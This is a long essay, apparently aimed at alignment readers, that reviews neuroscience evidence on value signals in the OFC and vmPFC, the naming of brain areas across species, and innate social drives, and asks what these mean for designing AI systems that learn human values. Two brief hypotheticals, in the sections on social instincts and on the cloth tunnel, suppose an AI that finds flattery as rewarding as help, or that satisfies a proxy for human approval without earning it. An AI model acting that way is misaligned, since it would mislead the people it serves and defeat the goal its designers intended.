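The NARPS results allow a rough estimate of how much a single fMRI study of value should change an opinion. If the amygdala hypotheses are false and vmPFC does respond to gains in the equal range group, as the pooled map indicates, then 5.7% of analyses supported a false hypothesis and 21.4% supported a true one, a likelihood ratio of 3.8. The ratio would be about 15 for the effect of losses on vmPFC in the equal indifference group, which 84.3% of teams found.

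These ratios assume that a laboratory settles on one analysis and reports the result. If it instead tried ten of the 70 analyses at random and published any positive result, it would have a 47% chance of reporting each false amygdala effect and a 93% chance of reporting the true response to gains, so the ratio would drop to 2. Even the effect that most teams found would have a ratio of only 2.1. An alignment researcher who wants to cite one study should therefore check whether the laboratory fixed its analysis in advance and whether other analyses give the same result. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend both practices, and also want laboratories to share their maps without thresholds so that others can pool them.

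A meta-analysis can support the more definite premise that the average BOLD signal in vmPFC and the ventral striatum rises with value when people make choices or receive rewards. That is enough to reject any theory that says no part of the brain tracks how good an option is. It doesn't establish whether the same neurons respond to different goods, or whether the signal drives the choice or follows from it.

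Neither kind of evidence can show what a particular person values, because individual differences repeat poorly from scan to scan. Nor does either help much with the design that Sarma and colleagues considered, in which an AI system infers people's values from their behaviour. Such a system must account for loss aversion. Someone with a λ of 2 will refuse a coin toss to win 15 or lose 10, and a system that assumed a λ of 1 would wrongly infer that she disliked gambling or cared little for money. But the evidence for λ comes from people's choices, and the system would make the same predictions whether the brain registered losses in vmPFC or in the amygdala.

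A harder question is whether the system should respect her loss aversion as part of what she values or treat it as a fear she would rather be without. A designer would probably learn more about this by asking her than by finding where her brain responds to losses. If losses activated her amygdala, concluding from this that the aversion is fear would be another reverse inference.

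## Whether the prefrontal cortex holds a single scale of value, and what its parts are called

Many neuroscientists go beyond the finding that vmPFC activity rises with value and propose that the brain puts the values of different goods, such as food, money and company, on a single scale and then picks the option with the highest value. They call this scale a common currency and usually place it in vmPFC and the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the underside of the frontal lobes.

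A single scale of value in the brain would be convenient for anyone building an AI system that has to learn what people want. Economists describe a consistent chooser with a utility function, which gives every option a number such that the chooser always prefers the option with the higher number. If brains computed these numbers, a designer could treat a person's preferences as one function, estimate it from a limited set of choices and perhaps check it against recordings from that person's brain. Sarma and colleagues wanted neuropsychology to supply a better starting guess about the structure of human values, and one number per option would be a very simple guess.

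Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, define a common currency as a scale on which each option has its own amount of value, regardless of what else is on offer. A ranking of the options is not enough for this. If someone prefers pears to apples and apples to plums, we still need to know how much she values each fruit to determine whether she would swap a pear for two plums.

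The notion of a subjective amount goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who used it in 1738 to explain a puzzle about gambling. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. The expected payout has no limit:

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

Yet few people would pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli argued that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If a payout's value is its logarithm, the game is worth the same as a guaranteed $2. Hayden and Niv point out that a value curve that flattens quickly enough to solve this puzzle fits people's other choices badly.

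Economists have mostly treated utility as a description of behaviour. Milton Friedman compared people to an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he had worked out the geometry. Neuroeconomists study choice by recording brain activity, and they look for utility values in that activity.

### Neurons and scans that track value

The best evidence for neurons that encode value on a single scale comes from monkeys choosing between two juices in Camillo Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory. If a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B, a drop of A is worth three drops of B to that monkey. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, describe three groups of neurons found in the orbitofrontal cortex during this task. "Offer value" cells track the value of one of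 the juices on offer, "chosen juice" cells signal which juice the monkey picks, and "chosen value" cells track the value of whatever it picks. A chosen value cell should fire about equally when this monkey takes one drop of A or three of B, although the flavour and volume differ. According to *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, the cells also keep the same code when the alternatives change, as they should if they encode value on a fixed scale.

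Electrical stimulation adds causal evidence. In earlier experiments, currents of 25 microamps or more biased the monkeys' choices in ways that suggested a change in the offer values. The strongest current, 125 microamps, also made choices more erratic, but a current that strong can spread to fibres serving other regions. In the 2022 experiments, Ballesta and colleagues therefore used only 5 to 15 microamps. They showed the two offers one after the other, so that the monkey could compare them only once the second appeared. Leaving out a term for the order of the offers, their model of the choices was

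P(choose B) = Φ(η × [ln(drops of B ÷ drops of A) − ln ρ])

where Φ converts any number into a probability, ρ (rho) is the exchange rate between the juices, and η (eta) measures how reliably the monkey follows that rate. Suppose ρ is 3 and the monkey can have one drop of A or six drops of B. If η is 3, it takes the better offer, B, 98% of the time. If η falls to 1.5, it does so only 85% of the time.

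Stimulation during the second offer lowered η and left ρ largely unchanged, while stimulation during the first offer did not lower η. The monkeys made no more errors than usual, responded as fast and did not simply repeat their last choice. The current seems to have disturbed the comparison without changing how much the monkeys valued each juice. These results, from two monkeys over 91 sessions of about 400 trials each, are strong evidence that OFC takes part in choices between juices. They are weaker evidence about choices between things like money and friendship, which have far less in common than two juices do.

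Imaging studies cover a wider range of goods. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, reviews studies in which activity in vmPFC and the ventral striatum increased with the value of food, money, attractive faces, consumer goods, social gains and moral outcomes. In some of these studies, activity also predicted the rate at which people would trade one good for another. Walasek and Brown (2023) reject the common-currency hypothesis in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, but they too describe a study in which the back part of vmPFC and OFC tracked people's exchange rate between money and attractive faces. As in the studies of shared pain, though, the scans can't show whether the same neurons respond to both rewards.

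Sripada also gives a theoretical argument, which he calls "How else?". Without a common scale, the brain would need a separate exchange rate for every pair of goods. For 100 goods, that makes 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 rates, and a person would have to revise 99 of them if one food stopped agreeing with her. With a common scale, she would need 100 values and would have to revise one. This efficiency makes it more likely that evolution produced a common scale, but people might also manage without storing most of the exchange rates.

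### Choosing without a value scale

A neuron's activity can vary with value without representing it. Hayden and Niv note that a better offer also brings more attention, more arousal and a more vigorous response, any of which could affect a neuron's firing. The cells may even represent only which option is present. In a study by Rich and Wallis, monkeys saw images that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice, and a computer program could identify the amount on offer from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). It might have worked equally well if the cells coded four distinct outcomes in no particular order. Some OFC cells fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relation to it, which is roughly the pattern a code for identity would produce by chance.

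Hayden and Niv propose showing a monkey two 0.05-millilitre offers together, in a combination it has never seen, and checking whether OFC responds as it does to a single 0.10-millilitre offer. The responses should match if OFC encodes value, but not if it encodes identity. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had tried this test.

Even if a cell passed, a harder problem would remain, because researchers can measure value only through choices. A cell whose firing matches a monkey's choices perfectly could represent the value behind them or the preference itself, and the match is about equally likely under either explanation. Experimenters can shift a preference without changing the goods, for example by drawing attention to one of them, and activity in OFC shifts too. Hayden and Niv take this as evidence against a value code. A defender could reply that attention changed the value, but a defender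 who explains every shift in preference this way is left with a theory that predicts little.

Hayden and Niv also dispute that the code stays fixed when the alternatives change. Tremblay and Schultz (1999), who first reported value-related cells in OFC, found that the cells responded weakly to an option paired with a better one and strongly to the same option paired with a worse one. Padoa-Schioppa and some other researchers later recorded more stable responses, but Hayden and Niv judge that in most findings the responses depend on the alternatives. *Compare first, evaluate later* (Hayden, 2025) describes a newer experiment by Perkins and Rich in which the options differed in sweetness and in the probability of getting the drink. OFC cells compared the options on one attribute at a time and did not combine sweetness and probability into one value. If the brain compares options this way first,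 it may never need to calculate the overall value of each.

People often seem to choose this way. Someone looking for a flat might take the cheapest, or choose by location if the rents are close. Rules of thumb like this reproduce many known oddities of human choice, and they work for goods with little in common.

A learner can also do without values and adjust its tendencies to act directly. Suppose four levers deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that strengthens whichever actions turn out better than expected may end up always pulling the third lever, with final weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It gets as much juice as possible, but anyone who read the weights as values would conclude that the fourth lever was worthless. Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues that suggests people learn somewhat like this. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards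 more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options, which they had learned to avoid, and the better of the punishing ones, which they had learned to choose, they tended to pick the punishing one. A value scale that adjusted to each pair could have the same effect, but it would not be a single scale.

Sripada replies that the learner with four levers did need a common currency while it was learning, because it had to express every outcome as an amount of reward to tell better from worse. He argues that all reinforcement learning uses such a currency during learning, even where none is present at the moment of choice. He grants that a person following a rule of thumb doesn't choose directly by value, but argues that she learns which rule to use from how well each has worked.

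This defence preserves only a weaker version of the hypothesis. If the currency operates only during learning, there is no list of values in the cortex to read. This weaker version does fit Byrnes's argument, which requires a reward signal that trains the brain but doesn't require a table of values in OFC. It is also uncertain whether that signal is a single number, because dopamine neurons vary.

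Walasek and Brown attack the hypothesis from the side of the goods. They imagine a university choosing between two candidates for a post. One has an h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite her, of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has 40 and 7. If research and teaching have no higher value in common, nothing determines whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. The committee can decide on one criterion alone, or it can count the criteria on which each candidate wins. Counting can go in circles, as with these three imaginary candidates:

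| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A | B | C |
| Teaching | B | C | A |
| Administration | C | A | B |

If A beats B on two criteria out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, then someone who goes by the majority of criteria prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can describe these preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. Kenneth Arrow proved a general theorem of this kind about combining different voters' rankings, and Walasek and Brown apply it to the criteria within one person's mind.

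They concede that it is hard to prove a negative. Their evidence is that people's valuations shift in ways that a stable scale would prevent. For instance, how much people will pay for pain relief depends heavily on how much money they have available. Sripada answers that a noisy or easily swayed scale might produce much of the same inconsistency. He explains the inconsistency with a model in which attention moves from one attribute to another and evidence for each option accumulates until one is chosen.

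In his example, which also involves job candidates, half of the judges pick A, who has the better personality, and half pick B, who works harder. If a third candidate much like A joins the list, A's share drops to about a quarter, the newcomer takes another quarter, and B keeps half. An AI system that assumed choices were proportional to value would infer from the first list that A and B were equally good, and from the second that B was twice as good as A. Sripada accepts that shifts like this rule out the utility function of economic theory, but he defends the common currency as a separate mechanism. So even on his account, we can't infer a utility function from the brain's common currency.

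### What happens when these regions stop working

If choices depend on values held in OFC, silencing OFC should disrupt those choices. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, tested this in six rats with a version of the monkeys' juice task. The rats chose between different numbers of food pellets in flavours such as banana and bacon, and the researchers calculated the ratio of pellets at which each rat had no preference. A laser silenced medial OFC from the start of the trial until the rat touched a screen to choose. If medial OFC supplied the value of the flavours while other regions counted the pellets, silencing it should have pushed the ratio towards one to one. Over 50 sessions, the ratio averaged 1.65 whether the laser was on or off, and the rats' choices were equally reliable.

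The experiment could have detected a shift of about a tenth. Silencing changed the same rats' behaviour in a task where each reward took more work than the last, so the method worked. The group had already silenced lateral OFC during the choice task and also found no effect on choice.

By contrast, Ballesta and colleagues report that when they silenced OFC in mice, the animals fell back on crude habits such as licking on one side or repeating the previous choice. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the literature on damaged and silenced OFC as conflicting. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that animals don't need OFC for simple choices when they have experienced the values directly. This could explain why the rats, which had weeks of practice with their pellets, chose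 normally, but it is less clear why the mice didn't.

Gardner and colleagues suggest that other regions may also have stood in for OFC. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (Stott and Redish, 2015) describes value-related signals in many regions, even the visual cortex. In one study of monkeys, signals about the chosen option appeared earlier in the ventral striatum than in vmPFC. Redundant value signals would explain why the ability to choose survives the loss of one region, but they also make it harder to say which signal is the common currency, or what happens when two of them conflict.

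On a rival theory, OFC represents a map of the task. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, illustrates this with a pedestrian at a crossing. Her map contains the places where she might end up (this pavement, the opposite one or the hospital) and the probability that walking or waiting will take her to each. Value can be one entry among others. In an fMRI study by Schuck and colleagues, people had to remember facts about earlier trials that were no longer on the screen, and medial OFC was the only region to carry all three of the hidden facts they needed.

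Lesion studies pose problems for both theories. Monkeys with OFC damage can still learn which objects bring food, which is surprising if the region stores value. But after eating their fill of one food, monkeys with damage to central OFC keep choosing the object that brings it, as if they could not update its value. The map theory doesn't easily explain why monkeys with extensive OFC damage did as well as healthy ones in a task that required them to track an unmarked change of strategy. Barack mentions a compromise by Knudsen and Wallis, in which OFC sets or updates the values attached to places on the map. If either the map theory or this compromise is right, someone who decoded a person's OFC activity to learn what that person valued might partly be decoding where the person thought they were in the task.

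In humans, the causal evidence comes mainly from patients. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reviews studies of vmPFC damage. One famous patient, EVR, could spend hours deciding where to eat, and drove to each restaurant to see how busy it was but still couldn't choose. Group studies show milder effects. Several found small increases in inconsistent choices or in circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A), but another did not. Studies of patience and of risk-taking also disagree. In a gambling task, patients enjoyed their winnings as much as other people did.

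Patients have clearer trouble when values change. They are slow to adjust when the rewarded and unrewarded options are swapped, and after eating their fill of a food they keep choosing the cue that predicts it. The review concludes that vmPFC probably makes preferences steadier but isn't essential for rational choice. One study of repeated choices found that patients' preferences varied more between occasions but were still largely transitive, meaning that a patient who preferred A to B and B to C usually preferred A to C. People can evidently weigh one good against another without an intact vmPFC, although the remaining tissue may have had years to take over some of its function.

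### One label for several areas

All of these results concern "OFC" or "vmPFC", and researchers don't agree on what those names cover. Anatomists divide the cortex into numbered areas according to how its cells look under a microscope. *The Human Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (Lopez-Persem, Verhagen and colleagues, 2019) and *The ventromedial prefrontal cortex and emotion regulation* (Alexander, Wood and Roberts, 2022) both list the areas that the vmPFC label has covered. Their lists differ from each other and from the definition in the review of patients, and all three overlap with Barack's definition of OFC.

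| Brodmann area | vmPFC for Messimeris and colleagues | vmPFC for Lopez-Persem and colleagues | vmPFC for Alexander and colleagues | OFC for Barack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 11, 12 and 13 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 24 | Lower part | No | Lower part | No |
| 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 32 | Lower part | Yes | Lower part | No |

Damage to area 14 would therefore be called a vmPFC lesion in one paper and a medial OFC lesion in another. Stott and Redish note that some authors treat the two names as synonyms. "Lateral" is ambiguous too, because Gardner and colleagues place the monkeys' value cells in lateral OFC, while Barack places them in central OFC and reserves "lateral" for area 12. Gardner and colleagues also report that human imaging has found value signals in medial OFC. The claim that "OFC encodes value in monkeys and humans"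 can thus combine evidence from two different regions.

Differences in how people's brains fold also complicate imaging. Lopez-Persem and colleagues traced the grooves of vmPFC in 57 people. All 114 hemispheres had the same two main grooves, but a third groove appeared in only 64% and a fourth in 44%. These extra grooves altered the layout of the others. Most imaging studies report coordinates on a standard template. In the template's left hemisphere, the ranges of heights at which the two main grooves were centred overlapped by about 7 millimetres, so a single coordinate can fall in one groove in one person and in the other in someone else.

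The pattern of grooves also affected where activity peaked. The study measured activity at rest, so it doesn't show how much the location of value signals varies. However, the researchers cite earlier work in which the grooves of OFC predicted where signals about experienced rewards appeared. Laboratories don't all use the same name for vmPFC, and even if they did, averaging across people could blur neighbouring areas together.

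### Matching rats to people

The confusion is worse across species. Laubach, Amarante and colleagues explain in *What, If Anything, Is Rodent Prefrontal Cortex?* (2018) that primate researchers mostly use "prefrontal" for areas at the side and underside of the frontal lobes, some of which have no counterpart in rodents. Rodent researchers mostly use the word for areas on the inner surface, which a primate researcher would often call anterior cingulate cortex.

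Atlases haven't settled the names of rat prefrontal areas. Laubach and colleagues found three abbreviations (PL, PrL and Cg3) for a single area, the prelimbic cortex. One of the most widely used rat atlases changed both names and borders between its 1998 and 2014 editions, replacing the traditional names with Brodmann's numbers to match those used for primates. Laubach and colleagues proposed their own primate counterparts for the rat areas. The human brain curves much more sharply than the rat brain around the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. When the researchers rotated the three main rat areas by the amount of this curve, each landed near a recognised part of the human cingulate cortex.

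| Traditional rat name | Brodmann number | Proposed human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior cingulate (Cg1) | 24 | Midcingulate cortex |
| Prelimbic | 32 | Pregenual anterior cingulate (in front of the bend) |
| Infralimbic | 25 | Subgenual anterior cingulate (below the bend) |

They also surveyed researchers by email and social media and received 38 replies. Only 8 of the 32 respondents who worked with rodents counted prelimbic cortex as part of the anterior cingulate, as did 8 of the 20 who worked with primates (some worked with both). Of the 36 who answered another question, 24 placed prelimbic cortex in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and 16 in vmPFC; six of them placed it in both. The sample was small and self-selected, but the respondents had all published on the prefrontal cortex, so the field as a whole is unlikely to agree more closely.

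Research on fear shows how this can mislead. An animal that has learned to fear a tone paired with shocks gradually stops fearing it if the tone keeps playing without shocks, a process called extinction. Silencing infralimbic cortex in rats disrupts extinction and the memory of it the next day. In nearly identical experiments with people, vmPFC activity changed when they recalled that a cue had become safe. Since rodent researchers often call infralimbic cortex "vmPFC", the rat studies seem to provide causal evidence that vmPFC calms fear, and the human studies seem to confirm it.

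Alexander and colleagues compared the location of the activity in people with area 25, the proposed human counterpart of infralimbic cortex. The activity lay well in front of area 25, in area 14 according to one atlas and area 10 according to another. Roberts's group then silenced area 25 in marmosets, small monkeys whose vmPFC is organised more like a human's. This reduced the marmosets' fear and sped up extinction, the opposite of the result in rats. The rat and human papers therefore agreed largely because they used the same name.

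The contrast between species may not be complete. In a mouse study, silencing only the infralimbic fibres that run to one deeper structure had an effect like the one in marmosets, so the rodent area may promote or calm fear, depending on the pathway. Still, a proposal to give an AI system a fear-calming module "like vmPFC" would combine causal evidence from one brain area with human evidence from another.

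Better names would help, but researchers have been slow to adopt them. In October 2018, Laubach and colleagues found 279 rat and mouse papers with "prelimbic" in the title and four with "area 32", the new name for the same region. They recommended that researchers report exact coordinates, publish images of every recording or injection site and stop using hybrid names such as "prelimbic medial prefrontal cortex". They also called for a workshop where laboratories, anatomists, funders and journal editors would agree on terms.

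Coordinates and images are useful whichever names prevail, because later readers can use them to reclassify the data. A shared name is riskier because it implies that two areas correspond. Area 25 and infralimbic cortex match well anatomically and have many of the same connections, yet silencing them had opposite effects on fear. Giving them the same name could make it even easier to assume that they do the same thing.

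### Which claims depend on an exact location

When people shop, they trade unlike goods against each other. How much of one good they will give up for another depends on the other options available, as it did with the job candidates. An AI system that learns preferences from behaviour has to handle both facts, which hold however anatomists divide the frontal lobes.

Choices alone can't settle whether the brain learns from a single reward signal, because that is a question about mechanism. But the answer doesn't depend on where vmPFC ends and OFC begins, and the brain could learn from a single reward signal even if neither region held a scale of value.

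Exact location matters for anyone who wants to read a person's values from her brain, copy a brain region's function into an AI system, or apply a result from rats to people. Each plan needs evidence about the same tissue, or about tissue whose function researchers have compared directly. Reading a person's values has a further problem that better brain maps would not solve. If Sripada is right, the brain assembles its values during the choice, influenced by attention and the other options. A perfect recording would then show what an option was worth to her in that setting, and the designer would still have to decide which setting to trust.

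## Innate social drives in mice and in patients

Byrnes traces kindness, guilt and the wish for status to innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which an AI system would lack unless its designers built in something similar. Byrnes thinks a moral argument moves people only if it eventually appeals to something they already care about. A stranger who said you ought to put pebbles in your ears would have to persuade you the same way. Someone without the drives behind sympathy and fairness could therefore follow every step of a moral argument and still not care about the conclusion.

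Experiments on mice can test whether innate social circuits exist. Explanations of how such a circuit could respond to an insult or a joke are still mostly theoretical. The claim that a mind can be intelligent without the usual social drives is based on evidence from human patients.

### How an innate circuit could respond to a joke

Byrnes uses laughter as his practice case in *A Theory of Laughter*, which he last revised in December 2024. He starts from an old idea that laughter is a play signal, like a dog's play bow. Young animals play-fight to practise for real fights, and the signal helps to keep the practice from turning into the real thing. He proposes that a small group of neurons, probably in the hypothalamus, follows a rule like this:

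IF there is some evidence of high stakes AND stronger evidence of low stakes, THEN laugh

"Evidence" here means innate bodily signals, such as those that speed up or calm the heart, not conscious beliefs. When a father tickles his daughter, his touch on a vulnerable part of her body triggers alarm, while his familiar presence makes her feel safe. The same touch from someone who terrified her would make her scream. People can't tickle themselves because their own movements don't startle them.

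Nothing in this rule mentions jokes. The connection comes from the Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one innate signal. A simple learning rule for such a predictor is

change in connection = learning rate × input × (actual signal − predicted signal)

Suppose an uncle always tickles a baby in the nursery, where she also spends quiet hours alone. The alarm signal is 1 during tickling and 0 otherwise, the learning rate is 0.4, and all connections start at zero. At the first tickling, the prediction is 0 and the error is 1, so the connections from the neurons that represent the uncle and the nursery both rise to 0.4. The next time she is alone there, the prediction is 0.4 but the signal is 0, so the nursery's connection falls by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, to 0.24. After many such days, the uncle's connection is close to 1 and the nursery's is close to 0, even though her genes did not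 specify which neurons would represent her uncle.

The predictor's output can then set off the innate reaction by itself, so she may begin to squirm when she hears him at the door. Years later, embarrassment, confusion and broken taboos can trigger the alarm. Byrnes suggests that a joke makes the listener see one situation in two ways in quick succession, one alarming and one harmless. Thoughts can change several times a second, but bodily arousal takes perhaps a second or two to fade, so the two signals overlap and the listener laughs.

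Marblestone writes in Asterisk that researchers have found these laughter circuits in tickled rats. This is a stronger claim than Byrnes makes, since he says he hasn't been able to work out which neurons apply the rule. Rats chirp at about 50 kHz, too high for people to hear, when they play or when someone tickles them. Researchers have pinpointed the part of the midbrain associated with these chirps, and Byrnes recommends tracing the connections back from there to find the controller. One candidate was a cluster in the hypothalamus called the parvafox nucleus, because destroying it reduced the chirps more than tenfold. But experiments that stimulated the cluster's cells suggest that they control defensive behaviour, and the damage may have spread to neighbouring cells. Rats play almost normally after surgeons remove their cortex, which is good evidence that the core of play is innate. Byrnes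 found no direct measurements of whether those rats still chirp.

The theory is easy to protect from counterexamples, because "high stakes" and "low stakes" stand for signals that nobody has identified. Byrnes concedes that a charge of special pleading would be "totally fair". But he has changed the rule in response to evidence. It originally required a social setting, partly because the psychologist Robert Provine had found that people laugh 30 times as often in company as alone. An autistic reader said this condition didn't fit their experience, and Byrnes eventually dropped it.

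### From laughter to compassion and spite

Byrnes says that laughter would not make an AI safer. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he uses the same components to explain why people care how others feel.

1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and other signs of people, and switch on a signal that means roughly "thinking of another person". Learned predictors can switch it on when nobody is there.
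2. For a fraction of a second, this signal draws attention away from the person's own bodily feelings. Any activity in the cortex that represents feelings then reflects how the other person seems to feel.
3. A Thought Assessor that learned from the person's own pleasure and displeasure reads this activity. Because the signal from the first step is on, the steering subsystem attributes the feeling to someone else.
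4. A further setting, for friend or enemy, determines whether the other person's pleasure is rewarding or unpleasant. Arousal determines how strongly.

In simplified form,

reward = importance of the encounter × (+1 for a friend, −1 for an enemy) × the other person's apparent pleasure

If the importance is 2 and the apparent pleasure is 0.5, a friend's good mood is worth 1 and an enemy's is worth −1. Byrnes argues that the same circuit also makes people want to be liked. It responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about the observer, so the observer learns to want others to feel pleasure when they think about her.

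Byrnes considers the innate detectors and the predictors "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the steps that involve attention, and calls the particular social circuits speculative and oversimplified at best. He doesn't know where the friend-or-enemy neurons are. The May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still presents the whole account as a sketch.

If the sketch is right, designers could not copy the human circuit unchanged, because the same machinery produces both compassion and spite. They would have to leave out the enemy setting, which might also remove something useful that depends on it. The circuit also rewards how pleased another person seems, so a capable AI with this drive might find flattery as rewarding as help.

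Rodents show some behaviour that looks like compassion. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and freed trapped companions if they were friendly with them. He notes that his circuit isn't needed to explain either result, since rats might just find the sound of a happy rat rewarding.

### Loneliness and mating in mice

The best causal evidence concerns simpler drives. *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on loneliness from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard. The researchers kept female mice alone for up to five days and measured how much contact each mouse sought when a cagemate returned. Longer isolation produced a stronger rebound, much as a longer fast produces a bigger meal. Of the six strains tested, two showed a weak rebound or none. The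 researchers used mainly the most sensitive strain for the remaining experiments, and they excluded males because fighting and mating would have confounded the results.

They then recorded neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus. About 26% of the cells that responded were active while a mouse was alone and stopped firing when it had company again. The others became active at the reunion. Hunger and physical restraint did not activate the first group, so those cells do not simply signal distress.

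The researchers used optogenetics to test what the cells do. When they switched on the isolation cells in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. The mice also avoided a chamber where this happened, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant. Silencing the isolation cells after a period of isolation reduced the rebound in social contact. Switching on the reunion cells also reduced the rebound, and mice preferred the chamber where that happened. Silencing the reunion cells had no effect, perhaps because the method reached only some of them.

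The circuit appears to detect company mainly through touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider showed about the same rebound as mice kept fully alone. When isolated mice ran through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, more than 90% of their isolation cells became less active and about 35% of their reunion cells became more active. Thirty trips through the cloth tunnel reduced the later rebound, but thirty through a bare plastic tunnel did not.

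The cloth tunnel illustrates a problem in reward design. Touch reliably indicates company in a nest, but cloth can partly satisfy a drive that depends on touch. Designers who wanted an AI to seek human company or approval would also have to choose a measurable proxy for it, and the AI might find a way to satisfy the proxy without the company or approval.

Whether a group of cells seems necessary for a behavior can depend on how researchers disable it. *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* (2025) describes preoptic neurons that became active when previously isolated females met another female. Temporarily silencing these neurons reduced the females' investigation, calls and mounting, but killing them reduced only the mounting. Activating them in group-housed mice increased investigation and calls, but did not reproduce the effect of isolation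 on mounting.

In *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025) investigated how a drive becomes an action. When they stimulated certain preoptic neurons, male mice sang and mounted females, other males and toy mice. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* reports a similar effect from another group of cells in the same area. In Salay and colleagues' experiments, the males mounted only when they touched the target during the stimulation. Numbing the face prevented mounting, but darkness didn't.

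To find where drive and touch combine, the researchers recorded 2,300 neurons in nine brain regions while a robotic arm brought objects to the faces of head-fixed mice. In one small region of the thalamus, about 40% of neurons fired more when touch and stimulation occurred together than for either alone, compared with 5 to 15% elsewhere. In most of these cells, the combined response was greater than the sum of the separate responses. For example, a cell that fired five extra spikes a second for touch and three for stimulation might fire sixteen extra for both.

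When researchers silenced a genetically defined group of these thalamic cells, only one of seven males mounted a female, compared with all seven controls. The males with silenced cells still sang and investigated about as much as usual. Activating the cells made males more likely to mount a female they were approaching, but never made them mount objects. The cells evidently trigger mounting when the drive to mate is already present. Byrnes groups the thalamus with the learning subsystem, even though these cells help control an apparently innate behaviour. The experiments did not test whether the cells' responses are learned.

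This is much stronger evidence of cause than any brain scan study of human values or empathy. It is less conclusive about whether the drives are innate, because the mice were adults that had already lived with others. The cells do have distinctive genetic markers, which makes a built-in circuit more likely. But a drive to seek contact is quite different from kindness, and a drive to mate is even less like it.

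### From mouse cells to human cells

Marblestone also draws on *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, in which Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) measured gene activity in 4.4 million cell nuclei from 55 mice and sorted the cells into 4,998 types, 97% of them neurons. The midbrain had the most diverse cell types, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla in the brainstem. Marblestone reads this as a sign that much of evolution's innovation was in the steering subsystem, because a learning system can have a fairly generic design, while a collection of instincts needs many specialised parts.

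The census is modest evidence for innate social drives in particular. The same regions also control breathing, body temperature, sleep and eye movements, which would require many specialised cells even if no social instinct existed.

Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct comparison of mice and people in *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*. They analysed 433,369 cells from 11 donors and found that neuron types are generally similar in the two species. However, 131 of the 413 human neuron types (32%) had no match in mice, and 70 of the 320 mouse types (22%) had no match in humans, partly because the human and mouse data covered somewhat different areas. Even in a part of the hypothalamus that both datasets covered well, 30 of 91 human types had no match.

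A match between mouse and human cell types doesn't guarantee that the cells work alike. In both species, certain appetite neurons carry GLP1R, the receptor that current obesity drugs act on, but the human neurons that carry it belong to a type whose closest mouse counterpart mostly lacks it. The map was made largely to study appetite and obesity, and matching genes can't show which human cells, if any, respond to being alone.

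Some evidence extends beyond mice. *Identification of neural circuits controlling male sexual behavior and sexual motivation* reports that the medial preoptic area is crucial to male sexual behaviour in every mammal studied. In a 2020 study of loneliness, Livia Tomova and colleagues scanned the brains of 40 people after ten hours of isolation and, on another day, after ten hours without food. A dopamine-rich part of the midbrain responded more to pictures of social activities after isolation and more to pictures of food after fasting. This fits the idea that people need company somewhat as they need food. But the finding is a correlation, and it involves a different brain region from the mouse experiments.

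### A learned standard for birdsong

Song learning in young zebra finches is a better-understood case of an innate drive that depends on something the animal has learned. *Correctness is its own reward* describes how a young male first memorises an adult tutor's song and then practises alone until he can reproduce it. He isn't fed for singing well, so his brain has to create its own reward by comparing his singing with the song he remembers.

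Recordings and lesions both suggest that dopamine carries this reward. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* cites studies in which dopamine activity tracked how well young finches sang each syllable. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* reports that young finches copied their tutors less well after dopamine was depleted in the part of the striatum they use to learn song. In *Neural activity in cortico-basal ganglia circuits of juvenile songbirds encodes performance*, Achiro, Shen and Bottjer (2017) found neurons in a cortex-like region whose firing also varied with similarity to the tutor's syllables, with some firing more for a closer match and others less. According to Asterisk, the error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate, because it is then performing rather than practicing.

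This makes it much more plausible that a brain can generate reward from a learned standard, which Byrnes's theory requires. It doesn't show that the human brain has hundreds of Thought Assessors, or that any of them deal with guilt.

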